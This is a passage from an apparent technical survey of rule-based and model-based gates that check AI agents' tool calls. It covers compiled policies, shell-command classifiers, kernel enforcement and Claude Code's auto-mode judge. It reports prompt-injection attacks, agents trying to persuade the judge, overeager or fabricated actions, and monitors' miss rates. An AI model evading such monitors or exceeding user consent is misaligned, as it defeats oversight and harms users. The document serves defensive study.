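2. EXTRACT gives each clause to a language model, which proposes rules of the form "block when this condition holds", using only conditions from the vocabulary. Ordinary code then works out the rule's type. In an earlier version, where the model wrote rules freely, it sometimes reversed them and blocked the permitted case. The pass runs five times, and the compiler later keeps only the rules that a majority of the runs produced.
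3. RESOLVE compares each candidate with the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects the ones that cannot work. It doesn't use a model.
4. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules, along with a record of every repair and rejection.

The third pass found these defects:

| Defect in the candidate rule | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| It blocks the tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
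| It demands confirmation for merely looking something up | 5 | 0 |
| It reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain can ever satisfy it | 5 | 0 |
| It covers all tools and the compiler can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

The first defect was in the authentication rule. The shop's policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by finding their account from an email address or from a name and zip code. A human reader would understand that the agent must be able to look up the account before the customer is authenticated. EXTRACT instead produced a rule that blocked every tool until then, including the two that look up the account, so no conversation could have got past its first step. RESOLVE repaired the rule by removing those two tools from the blocked set.

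After the repairs, the vote and the merging of duplicates from the five runs, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. To find out what the checks contributed, Yu and colleagues froze another set of candidates and compiled it with all the checks off. The compiler produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not function, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could not. The checks were still needed with a larger model. One of its rules required authentication in the airline domain, which has no tool for it, so the rule would have refused every call.

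### Replaying old conversations

RESOLVE can detect a rule that doesn't work, but not a working rule that misstates the policy. Yu and colleagues found an example while developing the compiler on a third domain, a telephone company. The policy required the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule forbade payment requests while the customer had an overdue bill, the only situation where the agent should send them. The rule passed every structural check because it named a real tool and a sensible predicate.

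They caught it by replaying the rule over recorded conversations in which an agent had worked without a gate. They used only conversations that the benchmark scored as successful and counted the tool calls the rule would have refused. It would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). The compiler had attached the same predicate to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. Discarding the whole rule would therefore have removed a useful check along with the harmful one.

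The method needs no new tests or model calls, but it depends on the recorded conversations. A successful conversation can contain a forbidden call that the benchmark didn't detect, so a refusal isn't always an error. Replay also reveals little about tools that the agent rarely used. The compiler flags a rule only if it refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls. One airline rule, which requires confirmation before a booking, refused 5 of 6 calls and so wasn't flagged. According to Yu and colleagues, most refusals of this kind were justified, because the agent had made a second change after the customer had confirmed only one.

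### How far violations fell

Yu and colleagues tested the finished gate against a separate set of handwritten rules, 16 for the airline domain and 11 for retail. Among calls that changed data, the share that broke one of these rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline domain (234 of 353 to 3 of 116) and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail (188 of 611 to 40 of 582). With the gate in place, the airline agent made only about a third as many changes but completed 47.6% of its tasks, up from 39.2%, though that difference could be due to chance. The retail agent's success rate hardly changed.

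Both policies require the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes the database, and how much the violation rate falls depends on how one reads that rule. If the agent lists three changes and the customer answers "yes", that could confirm all three or only the first. The figures above assume that each change needs its own confirmation. If one "yes" covers the whole list, the gate lowers the violation rate from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for retail. The gate helps under either reading, but almost half of the airline agent's apparent violations depend on which reading is right, and the policy doesn't make that clear.

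Some clauses never became rules. The compiler drew candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Two clauses it missed, about where refunds may go and about exchanging an item for itself, account for 21 of the 40 remaining retail violations. When a clause is missing, the gate allows calls that violate it and produces no error message.

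A compiled rule can also lose meaning because its predicate can't read the relevant fact. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) compiles policy documents into guard code for each tool. *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that these guards don't receive the conversation, so they can't check whether the customer agreed to anything. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates policies into the logic language Datalog, and its airline rules do use the conversation, for instance to find the customer's reason for cancelling. *PolicyGuard* objects that the published rules do this by searching for keywords, which fails when a customer phrases the reason differently. NOMOS has a similar weakness. In some of its tests, the gate checks whether the user asked for a change by looking for verbs such as "update" or "pay",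 and it refused a legitimate request to "add an event" because "add" wasn't among them.

### Written by hand, compiled once or generated for each task

A person can write the rules instead of a compiler. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four small checks for the same airline domain. Each compares a proposed call with recorded data rather than with the agent's account of events. With GPT-4o mini, a fairly weak model, the checks raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%. They helped because the airline's tools don't reject forbidden changes, and a forbidden change usually makes the task fail.

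The checks varied widely in accuracy. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the benchmark's reference solution and counted it as false if the solution included the refused change. The check on cancellations was right in all 161 of its refusals. A check that required the agent to read a record before changing it was right in 70 of 90, and the one on baggage allowances was right in only 2 of 42, a precision of 5%. The same people wrote all the checks as short pieces of deterministic code, working from the same policy. Writing checks by hand avoids a model's misreadings, but the author can still misread the policy, and the only way to discover the bad check was to count how many of its refusals were right.

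In the only direct comparison, hand-written rules did no better than compiled ones. Yu and colleagues ran their airline agent with 16 hand-written rules and with 10 rules that the compiler had produced using a small model on their own machines. The agent completed 42.8% of its tasks with the hand-written rules and 47.6% with the compiled ones. With only 50 tasks, the result suggests that compiled rules can match hand-written ones, but it is weaker evidence that they are better.

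Both kinds of rule stay the same whatever the user asks for. That suits an airline's service desk, but a general assistant needs to send money when asked for a refund and must not send any when asked to summarize the inbox. Several systems therefore have a model write new rules for each task. In *Progent* (2025), the model reads the user's request, sets limits on the arguments of each relevant tool and may revise the limits as results come in. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) translates the request into logical conditions and a plan. On 144 tasks, this reduced the share with failures from 77% to 39%.

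*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates more detailed rules. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy can allow one payment, to Acme, for an amount in the list of invoices, and only after the agent has read that list. The model that writes the policy is normally given only the user's request and the tool documentation, so an attacker who plants instructions in an email or web page can't influence the rules unless the user has told the agent to follow that page. Progent is more exposed to this attack because it shows the results of tool calls to the model that updates its rules.

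Tiffany and colleagues tested the rules themselves by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checking whether the policy allowed any sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office and banking tasks, the generated policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks, compared with 83% to 87% for a plain list of permitted tools. On a benchmark of longer tasks, where the attacks misuse tools that the task needs, the generated policies ruled out 65% and the plain list 32%. Agents under the generated policies completed nearly as many tasks as agents with no policy.

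The failures resemble those of compiled rules, but nobody reviews these rules before they take effect. One policy required a booking at the "London Luxury Hotel", the user's name for it, but the database listed "London Luxury". Another misspelled an argument's name, which left the real argument unrestricted. Some specified which folder the agent could write to but not which file. Writing the policy also took 43 to 100 seconds per task on AgentDojo, more than half of the total running time.

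Yu and colleagues compared the two approaches by running Progent and their own compiled gate on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the same model. Without protection, attackers achieved their goal in 46.5% of cases. Progent reduced this to 5.6%, a weaker result than its developers had reported, and the compiled gate reduced it to zero. Most of the attacks that got past Progent occurred in tasks such as "pay the bill, like last month". The request doesn't name the recipient, so rules derived from it can't restrict payments to the right account. The compiled rule allowed payments only to recipients that the user had named or had dealt with before, however the user phrased the request. Yu and colleagues were testing their own system, and they wrote the banking policy themselves because the benchmark doesn't include one.

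Their other results show that a fixed rule can also block legitimate actions. In one task the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the correct account number appears only in that file. The gate refused the payment because it treats a number found by reading as untrustworthy. A rule about named recipients puts the real bill and the attacker's fake one in the same mixed category. This did little harm in banking, where most recipients are familiar. In AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, similar rules cut the agent's success from 90.5% to 14.3% when no attack was under way, because ordinary requests there require the agent to act on things it has just read, such as an article a colleague has posted and the user wants summarised.

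The choice between these methods depends mostly on where the necessary facts are. A prohibition that holds for every task belongs in a standing rule, which people can inspect and replay before use. What a particular user wants appears only in the request, so a rule about it can't be written until the request arrives. An operator can also require both methods to allow an action. Either can then block a violation the other misses, but a false block by either also stops the agent.

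### What a proof does not cover

Some developers go further and prove mathematically that their gate enforces its rules. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write policies in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. Their policies for three τ²-bench domains contain 45 rules. They proved that any call the gate allows satisfies the formal policy, under a separate mathematical definition of what the policy means. Testing can't give that assurance because it covers only the cases somebody tried.

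Let W be the set of actions that the written policy permits, F the set that the formal policy permits and G the set that the gate allows. The theorem establishes

G ⊆ F.

The company wants G ⊆ W, meaning that the gate allows nothing the written policy forbids. That also requires F ⊆ W, which Lean can't prove because a proof needs formal definitions of both sets, and W exists only as English sentences and the intentions behind them. With the reversed rule about overdue bills, for example, one could correctly prove in Lean that a gate blocks every payment request to a customer with an overdue bill, even though that gate would prevent the company from collecting its debts.

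Sankar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A language model drafted their formal policies and people corrected them, but the proofs don't catch errors or omissions in that process. The guarantee also assumes that the gate receives accurate facts about the customer's account, and it doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record that the customer has agreed.

Their results show how the formal policy differs from the written one. Without the gate, agents made at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids. With it they made none, as the theorem guarantees. A language model that judged the same work against the written policy flagged 9.7% of conversations without the gate and 6.5% with a version of the gate that explains its refusals. When the researchers examined the 88 conversations flagged with that version, they found that some flags were the judge's mistakes, while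 others involved requirements that nobody had formalised or false records of the customer's consent. Two of the formal policy's rules are also stricter than the written policy requires, and those two alone stopped 164 calls.

Comparing two independently written formal versions of a rule can expose slips, but it can't show that either version matches the written rule, because both translators may misread the same sentence. This happened in the NOMOS evaluation. The airline's policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", but a separate clause lets passengers change cabin even on a basic economy ticket if they keep the same flights. The compiled rule blocked those cabin changes. The hand-written rule that Yu and colleagues used to check it contained the same mistake, so the two agreed perfectly. They found the error only when they gave a language model the full policy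 and the conversations behind a sample of refusals, and checked its answers against the booking records. At least four of the refusals were wrong, and the model had misread the same sentence in one of those four.

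## Classifying commands and code by their effects

A gate can have the right formal rule and still fail to recognise the actions the rule covers. Most rules about commands concern their effects, such as deleting customer records or sending code outside the company, but before a command runs, the gate has only the command's text and whatever it can look up about the computer.

Let eff(s, σ) be the effect of running the text s when the computer is in state σ, which includes its files and settings. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) defines an operation by the change a command makes to that state, so two commands that make the same change perform the same operation.

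Differently written commands can have the same effect, and one command can have different effects in different places. A longer list of commands can deal with the first problem case by case, but not with the second. For instance, the command that runs a project's tests executes whatever code the test files contain at that moment. This one command is therefore a mixed category, and no list of commands can separate its harmless runs from its harmful ones.

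Designers have tried four remedies: writing lists of commands, analysing a command before it runs, executing only what the gate has analysed, and moving the check into the operating system, where the effect takes place.

### Lists of allowed and denied commands

A denylist names commands the agent may not run, and an allowlist names commands it may run without asking. A command on neither list usually goes to a person or a judge. Checking a command against the lists is fast and always gives the same result for the same text, and anyone can look up why a command was blocked.

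A gap in a denylist can let a prohibited action through, whereas a gap in an allowlist causes, at worst, a needless question or a false block. Chen and Lin found that at least 69% of 1,709 denylists from public software projects failed to block everything they were evidently meant to block. An allowlist is therefore the safer default, as long as its entries stay narrow.

Many Claude Code users write rules that allow almost any command. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules as of June, and that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also reported that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% allow an interpreter, which it calls "essentially equivalent in practice". Anthropic doesn't specify whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are percentages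 of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed almost anything. If they are percentages of rule writers, about 24% of all active users did.

An interpreter runs programs written in a language such as Python or JavaScript. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" checks only the first word, but the command's effect depends on the program Python runs. That program can delete files, open network connections and start other software, so it can do nearly everything the user's account can.

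Claude Code's auto mode suspends allow rules this broad because they would let commands skip the reviewing model. The rules stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

An allow rule is accurate if every command it matches is harmless in every state the computer might be in. A rule for the command that prints the name of the current folder is accurate. Rules for running an interpreter or a project's tests are not, although an operator may accept the risk of running tests because a coding agent can hardly work without doing so.

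### Estimating the effect before a command runs

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a gate that uses static analysis to estimate what a shell command will do. The gate receives one command at a time, along with the location of the agent's workspace and some information about the file system, but not the user's request or the conversation. It works in five steps:

1. It normalises the command by removing wrappers and undoing common kinds of quoting and encoding. It does this with a fixed set of rewrites and runs nothing.
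2. It parses the result into programs, arguments and the connections between them, and scores the structure from 0 to 1. A simple command scores 0, and one that feeds its output to an interpreter scores 1. If the parser fails on a command that contains high-risk words, the gate blocks the command.
3. It scores the command's meaning, paths and patterns, again from 0 to 1. A dictionary of about 250 program names supplies the meaning: 0 for reading files, 0.40 for network transfers, 1 for destructive programs. The path score depends on what the command touches and how. Reading an ordinary system file scores 0.10, writing to it scores 0.70, and any access to stored credentials scores at least 0.85. The pattern score comes from 139 rules for known attack techniques, and rules taken from a public catalogue carry more weight.
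4. It combines the four scores:

   score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

5. It allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. In between, it blocks the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough, such as a write to a protected file, and otherwise asks a judge.

One of the examples is a harmless command that copies a finished build of some software to another machine. Its meaning score is 0.40, because it is a network transfer. Its path score is 0, because the copied folder is in the workspace. Its pattern score is 0.75, because one of the rules flags transfers between machines, and its structure score is 0. The total is

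0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.345,

so the command went to the judge, which allowed it. The score is not a probability of harm. Liu and colleagues tuned the weights and thresholds on a separate set of commands, and if the pattern score had been 0.77 instead of 0.75, the gate would have blocked the transfer without asking the judge.

In a test on 549 commands, 220 of them dangerous, CARE caught 167 of the dangerous ones (75.9%) and wrongly blocked 3 of the 329 safe ones (0.91%). It took 2.32 milliseconds per command on average. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of dangerous commands caught, was 85.64%. A list of 22 text patterns caught only 17% of the dangerous commands but blocked no safe ones.

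The researchers tested how much each step mattered by switching the steps off one at a time in a version without the judge. Removing the dictionary of programs lowered F1 by 27 points, removing the path check lowered it by 17, and removing the parser lowered it by less than 2. Most of the accuracy therefore came from knowing what a program is for and what it acts on, which predict a command's effect better than its structure does.

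Even so, CARE missed 53 of the 220 dangerous commands. If 1% of an agent's commands were dangerous, the same rates would give 24 misses and about 90 false blocks in every 10,000 commands. Lowering the bottom threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 lets the version without the judge catch 213 dangerous commands, up from 167, but it also blocks 76 safe ones, up from 6. The 46 dangerous and 70 safe commands that scored between those thresholds form a mixed category, and telling them apart would take another predicate.

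CARE's rate of false blocks was also higher on other commands. In three further tests, it blocked between 8% and 13% of the safe commands, some of which look dangerous out of context.

In another test, the judge made CARE less effective. A language model wrote 600 commands in pursuit of harmful goals, and the researchers ran them in an isolated environment to see which ones worked. Without a gate, 74.8% succeeded. CARE's fixed rules reduced this to 37.3%, but adding the judge raised it to 52.5%. The judge was the same model that had written the commands, which may be why it accepted so many of them.

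### Upper bounds on what code can do

A low CARE score guarantees nothing about a command's effect. Another kind of static analysis computes an upper bound instead. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, applies it to skills, which are extensions by outside developers that give an agent new abilities. The analysis covers eight resources, including files, the network, the shell and databases, and ranks access to each on a scale of four levels:

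none < read < write < admin

Every skill gets one level per resource, so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible categories. The analysis starts with "none" everywhere and raises a level whenever it finds an operation that might need more. A web address raises the network level to at least "read", and a shell command raises the shell level to at least "write". Since levels never go down, the analysis only has to examine each operation once and keep the maximum. It then compares the result with the access that the skill's author declared, and the skill passes if

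inferred(r) ≤ declared(r) for every resource r.

Suppose a weather skill declares "read" access to the network and nothing else. If its code also runs a shell command, the analysis infers "write" access to the shell and reports a violation, even if the command only prints the date. The analysis is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it may overstate what the extracted operations do but never understates it.

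The guarantee covers only operations that the analysis can extract from the skill's files, so it does not cover commands that a skill assembles while running. A skill that passes may still be harmful. For example, a skill with permission to read files and use the network can misuse both without exceeding its declared access.

Bhardwaj says the theorem concerns access, not malware detection. In an artificial benchmark, his software flagged 250 of 270 malicious skills and none of 270 benign ones, but a catalogue of dangerous patterns alone could detect all 250, so the experiment is weak evidence for the capability analysis. The 20 missed skills include all eight that used the name of an organisation's internal skill. A scanner can't detect this deception from a skill's files alone, because it also needs a list of the organisation's internal names.

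### Executing exactly what the gate checked

Most gates for shell commands parse a command's text to decide whether to allow it, then pass the same text to a shell, which may parse it differently. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) avoids the second parse with ShellPlan, a gate that turns the text into a plan once, checks the plan and then executes that same plan.

ShellPlan accepts only a restricted part of Bash, a widely used shell language. The plan is a tree of simple commands, each with the form

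⟨A, w₀ w₁ … wₙ, R⟩.

Here A is a list of settings for the command, w₀ is the program's name, w₁ to wₙ are its arguments, and R lists the files it takes input from or sends output to. The program's name must appear literally in the text, so the gate doesn't have to compute which program will run. Simple commands can run in sequence, run depending on whether an earlier one succeeded, or pass their output to another command. For example, a command line that searches the source files for a word and counts the matches becomes two simple commands, where the first sends its output to the second.

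The gate checks every part of the tree. For each of 20 common utilities, it has a specification of the permitted options and number of arguments. Anything outside the specification goes to a person for approval. The specifications are needed because a program's name alone doesn't determine its effect. A program used mainly for reading may also have options that change files. Some arguments contain variables, so they get their final values only when the plan runs. ShellPlan checks these arguments again just before it starts the program, which it does directly through the operating system, without a shell.

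Li proves two theorems about this design. According to the first, if ShellPlan rejects a plan, it starts none of the plan's commands and opens none of its output files. If it accepts the plan, it starts only commands that have passed its checks and a few fixed, read-only programs that it uses for checking. No part of the original text reaches a shell. Li proves this by induction on the height of the tree. Every command goes through the same checks before it starts, and a nested plan is always smaller than the one containing it, so the result for smaller plans extends to larger ones.

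The second theorem limits effects. If every program in the plan has a specification, the plan can write only to its permitted output files, apart from a few temporary and index files. This assumes that the programs and settings outside the agent's workspace are trustworthy and that each utility behaves as its specification describes. The theorem doesn't limit what the programs read, so it doesn't prevent a leak by itself. It also doesn't cover test runners and build tools, which execute the project's own code. An operator can allow them, but ShellPlan then controls only which program starts and with what arguments.

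Li tested ShellPlan by giving ten models 19 tasks each, nine of which were attacks. Without a gate, 62 of the 90 attacks succeeded, and with ShellPlan none did. The models completed 93 of the 100 harmless tasks without a gate and 74 with ShellPlan. The median delay was 1.28 milliseconds per task, so the main drawback was that the models completed fewer harmless tasks.

Weaker models accounted for most of the loss. Six frontier models succeeded in all 60 attempts at harmless tasks without a gate and in 56 with ShellPlan, while four smaller models fell from 33 out of 40 to 18. The test probably exaggerates the loss, because four of the ten harmless tasks deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, and nobody was available to approve the commands it referred, so every referral acted as a refusal. In a separate test on individual commands, ShellPlan referred 12 of 161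 read-only commands (7.5%) and allowed none of the 316 commands that did more than read.

### Enforcing rules in the operating system

ShellPlan's guarantee ends when a program starts running the project's code. To cover what happens after that, the ActPlane system of Zheng and colleagues adds checks to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The checks run when a program starts, when it opens or changes a file, and when it connects to a network. They apply to the agent's process (its running program) and to every process it starts, directly or through a script.

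Some rules depend on several events, so ActPlane attaches labels to processes, files and network endpoints. Let L(x) be the set of labels on x. When a process p reads a file f, it picks up the file's labels:

L(p) ← L(p) ∪ L(f)

When p writes to f, the file picks up the labels of the process:

L(f) ← L(f) ∪ L(p)

A process also passes its labels to any process it starts.

Suppose a file of passwords has the label "secret", and a rule forbids processes with that label from connecting to the network. One program reads the passwords and writes a summary. An hour later, another program reads the summary and tries to contact a server. The label has spread from the password file to the first program, then to the summary, then to the second program, so ActPlane blocks the connection. A gate that judged each command separately could easily miss the violation, because no single command involves both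 the password file and the server.

The labels record contact between objects but not what the objects contain, so ActPlane blocks the connection even if the summary gives only the number of passwords. Ordinary events add labels and never remove them, so more files and processes can become restricted over a long session, which makes false blocks more likely.

An ActPlane rule can either block an operation before it happens or terminate the process afterwards. If the operation can't be undone, the rule needs to block it.

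ActPlane reached the right outcome in 75.8% of the 190 sequences of coding work that Zheng and colleagues used to test translated rules. Three gates that examined only tool calls did so in 45% to 49%. These gates did about as well as ActPlane when the agent broke a rule directly, but they caught almost none of the violations in which a harmless-looking command set off the forbidden operation. When there was a violation, the right outcome required the system to detect it and the agent to then comply. Without an explanation of each block, ActPlane detected nearly as many violations but reached the right outcome in only 53.7% of cases.

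The checks made a typical agent's work take 1.9% longer and compiling the Linux kernel, a much more demanding job, take at most 8.4% longer.

Zheng and colleagues also tested ActPlane on 361 workplace and personal tasks that call for something unsafe, using rules that a model wrote from each task's description. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them. ActPlane prevented 78 of these (74%), but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks the agent had handled safely without it. In some of the 28 cases it failed to stop, the harm was in the wording of a message or the contents of a file. In others, the agent changed data inside a separate service, where ActPlane had no checks.

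An operating system can record that a process wrote 4,000 bytes or connected to a certain address, but these records usually don't show the action's purpose. An airline's agent may send an encrypted message to the same server whether it is looking up a booking or canceling one, so a kernel rule would have to allow both or block both. A gate that examines tool calls can easily distinguish them, because the agent uses a different tool for each.

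ActPlane's rules can also refer to programs by name, but these rules, like lists, don't cover other programs that may have the same effect. Rules about files and network connections are more robust because they apply no matter which program writes the file or makes the connection.

### Choosing where to observe

The methods differ in what they examine, what they guarantee and what they cost:

| Method | What it examines | What it guarantees | Errors and costs |
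|---|---|---|---|
| Command lists | The text of a command | The same verdict on the same text | Misses from incomplete denylists and broad allow rules |
| CARE | The structure, programs and paths in one command | Nothing about the effect | 24% of dangerous commands missed and 0.9% of safe ones blocked in the main test |
| Capability analysis | The operations it can extract from a skill | Those operations stay within the declared access | Possible false alarms, and no protection from misuse of declared access |
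| ShellPlan | The plan that it will execute | Only checked commands start, and specified utilities write only to permitted files | 74 of 100 harmless tasks completed, against 93 without a gate |
| ActPlane | Program, file and network events | A check on every event that reaches its hooks | 1.9% to 8.4% more running time, and interventions in 16% of safe tasks |

A gate should sit where it can obtain the fact that the rule depends on and where the agent can't bypass it. These requirements often conflict, as with the rule that private code must not leave the organisation. A `git push` command may refer to its destination by a nickname, so the text doesn't show where the code is going. A static analyser can look up the nickname's address in the project's settings, but the address may not show whether the repository is public. The kernel can detect the connection, but a hosting company may serve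 public and private repositories from the same machines. The hosting service has a record of which repositories are public, so a gate that queries the service can apply the rule correctly. But if that gate examines only explicit push commands, it will miss a script that uploads the code by other means.

Computer security's principle for the second requirement is complete mediation, which means that the reference monitor must check every request that crosses the security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that the monitor can consist of several enforcement points, such as a gateway for tool calls and a proxy for network traffic, provided that together they cover every relevant action and the agent can't bypass them.

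To enforce the rule about private code, an operator could use the operating system to block all network connections from the agent's processes except those to a gateway. The gateway would hold the password for the hosting service, check with the service whether the destination is public, and then allow or refuse the push. The operating system doesn't need to recognise a push, and the gateway doesn't need to analyse scripts, because a script has no other route to the network. The network block and the gateway become part of the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the rule to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends keeping these components small and purpose-built, since a fault in either could let private code out.

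## Using a language model to judge actions

Many rules for agents depend on what the user asked for and what they would object to. A gateway can't look up whether the user wanted a particular push, as it can look up whether a repository is public. Developers have therefore replaced the person who used to approve each action with a language model. Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example, and Anthropic made it the default on several of its plans in August 2026.

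### The path of one action

Suppose a user types "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a Git repository, and it can exist on the user's machine, on a shared server or on both. The agent finds the branches on the server whose names fit a pattern and proposes a command that deletes them all. Anthropic adapted this case from its internal log of incidents. When it described auto mode in March 2026, the gate had three tiers:

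1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once. So do actions that match the user's own allow rules, apart from the very broad rules that auto mode suspends.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the judge, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of further agents.

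Deleting the branches takes a shell command, so the command goes to the judge. The judge starts with a fast filter, in which the model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word answer without reasoning. If the filter doesn't flag the command, it runs. If the filter flags it, the model receives the same text again with a different final instruction, to reason before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so few are delayed by the reasoning step.

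In the reasoning stage, the judge compares the action with a list of block rules, looks for an exception, and then considers what the user intended. Deleting the branches fits the rule against irreversible loss. No exception covers it, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, so the judge should block the command. The agent then receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to proceed and not to work around the block.

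The default list had more than twenty block rules in four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security, for example by switching off logging
- relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an unknown repository
- bypassing review or interfering with other people's work, for example by changing jobs the agent didn't create

The exceptions are for routine actions that technically match a block rule, such as installing a package that the project already lists.

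Several block rules depend on what counts as outside the organisation. Auto mode defines this with a trust boundary, which is a prose description of the organisation's repositories, storage and services. By default, it includes little more than the current project and its repository. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the judge will block an upload to a team's own cloud storage until somebody adds that storage to the description.

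### What the judge reads

Auto mode sends the judge the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's prose and the results of those calls. According to Anthropic's documentation, the judge now also receives the project's CLAUDE.md file and, when a command could discard unsaved work, a report on whether there is any.

Anthropic removes the prose because the agent might persuade the judge to allow a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. It removes the tool results because hostile text usually reaches an agent through files and web pages, and text that the judge never receives can't manipulate it directly. Anthropic also argues that the judge seldom needs the results. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to an unknown address, sending them goes against the user's intent wherever the idea came from.

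Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs. When the judge also received the prose and the tool results, it did worse on overeager actions, which serve the user's goal but go beyond what the user authorised. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had clearly requested.

The main loss is that the judge often can't tell where a detail in an action came from. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent looks through the jobs on a shared computer and cancels job abc123. The judge sees the job number but not the list of jobs, so it can't check whether the job is the user's or whether the agent made the number up. The judge may also lack the facts that determine what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command for clearing out old build files. In one project it deletes only those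 files, but in another it deletes the source code, because the two projects have different build settings.

When an agent delegates part of its work to a helper agent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message in the helper's conversation. A judge that read only that conversation would treat everything in the instruction as authorised by the user. Auto mode therefore has the judge review the instruction before the helper starts, when the judge can still compare it with the user's actual messages.

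### Results on real and synthetic actions

Anthropic tested the judge on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. The second was 52 overeager actions, also from real sessions, that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic leaks missed (of 1,000) |
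|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Reasoning cut false blocks from about 850 to 40, but it also let through 39 more leaks and about five more overeager actions. It reversed about 95% of the filter's wrong flags, 11% of its correct flags on overeager actions and 4% of its correct flags on leaks. An operator who cared only about misses could use the filter alone, but it would wrongly block about one in every 12 ordinary calls.

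The judge probably missed fewer leaks because sending secrets to a strange address looks wrong whatever the user has said, whereas an overeager action is often something the user might have requested. The 17% is rough because one more miss among the 52 actions would raise it by about two percentage points.

### Consent depends on the conversation

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent, as in the "clean up the PR" case. To see why consent is hard to judge, let a be an action and h the conversation so far. For many dangerous actions the rule has the form

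a is forbidden ⇔ a is dangerous and h does not authorise a.

Authorisation is therefore a relation between an action and a conversation. Suppose the agent proposes a force-push, which is a push that overwrites the history stored on the server. The command is the same in each of these cases:

| What the user has said | Is the force-push authorised? |
|---|---|
| "Clean up the PR" | No. The user may want a clearer description or tidier code. |
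| "You can force-push" | No. The user hasn't said which branch. |
| "Force-push this branch" | Yes. |
| "Force-push this branch", then "wait until I've reviewed it" | Not until the user lifts the condition. |

A gate that examined only the command would put these four cases in one mixed category. The answers in the table follow Anthropic's current documentation. An approval must name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and it normally covers one action. A restriction stays in force until the user lifts it, even if the agent believes the restriction's condition has been met.

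The last row also shows that a later message can withdraw permission, so the judge has to read the whole conversation. In a long session, part of it may be missing. Claude Code, for example, condenses old messages to save space, which can remove a restriction stated in one of them. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen.

*Ajar* (2026), a study of how much various defences allow agents to do, illustrates how heavily auto mode relies on the user's words. In one experiment, the researchers instructed the agent to propose particular tool calls. Auto mode denied some of the calls when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds an application's standing instructions, but allowed every call they tried when the same instruction was in the user's message.

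According to Anthropic, the misses happen because the judge finds something resembling approval and doesn't check whether it covers everything the action would do. An earlier approval of a similar action can cause the same mistake. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

A stricter reading of consent would prevent some of these misses, but people use agents partly to avoid spelling out every step. A user who writes "fix the failing tests" wants the agent to edit files that the message doesn't name. If the judge required a specific instruction for each edit, it would block most of the work. Auto mode requires a specific instruction only for actions that match a block rule, so the judge still has to decide how specific the instruction must be. Anthropic has since made some actions, such as leaking data, stay blocked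 even if the user consents.

### Deliberately ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on requests with unclear scope. The benchmark, AmPermBench, covers four tasks, which are deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting old files from cloud storage. Each task has 32 versions that combine four degrees of explicitness, four degrees of breadth and two levels of risk, making 128 requests in total. In the job-cancelling task, the user names one job in the narrowest versions and refers to "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers in the broadest.

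For each request, a reference answer lists the objects that the agent may change. These objects must match the ticket numbers, be in the right part of the system and belong to the user. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and a language model labeled each one by comparing it with the reference answer. A person checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 44.

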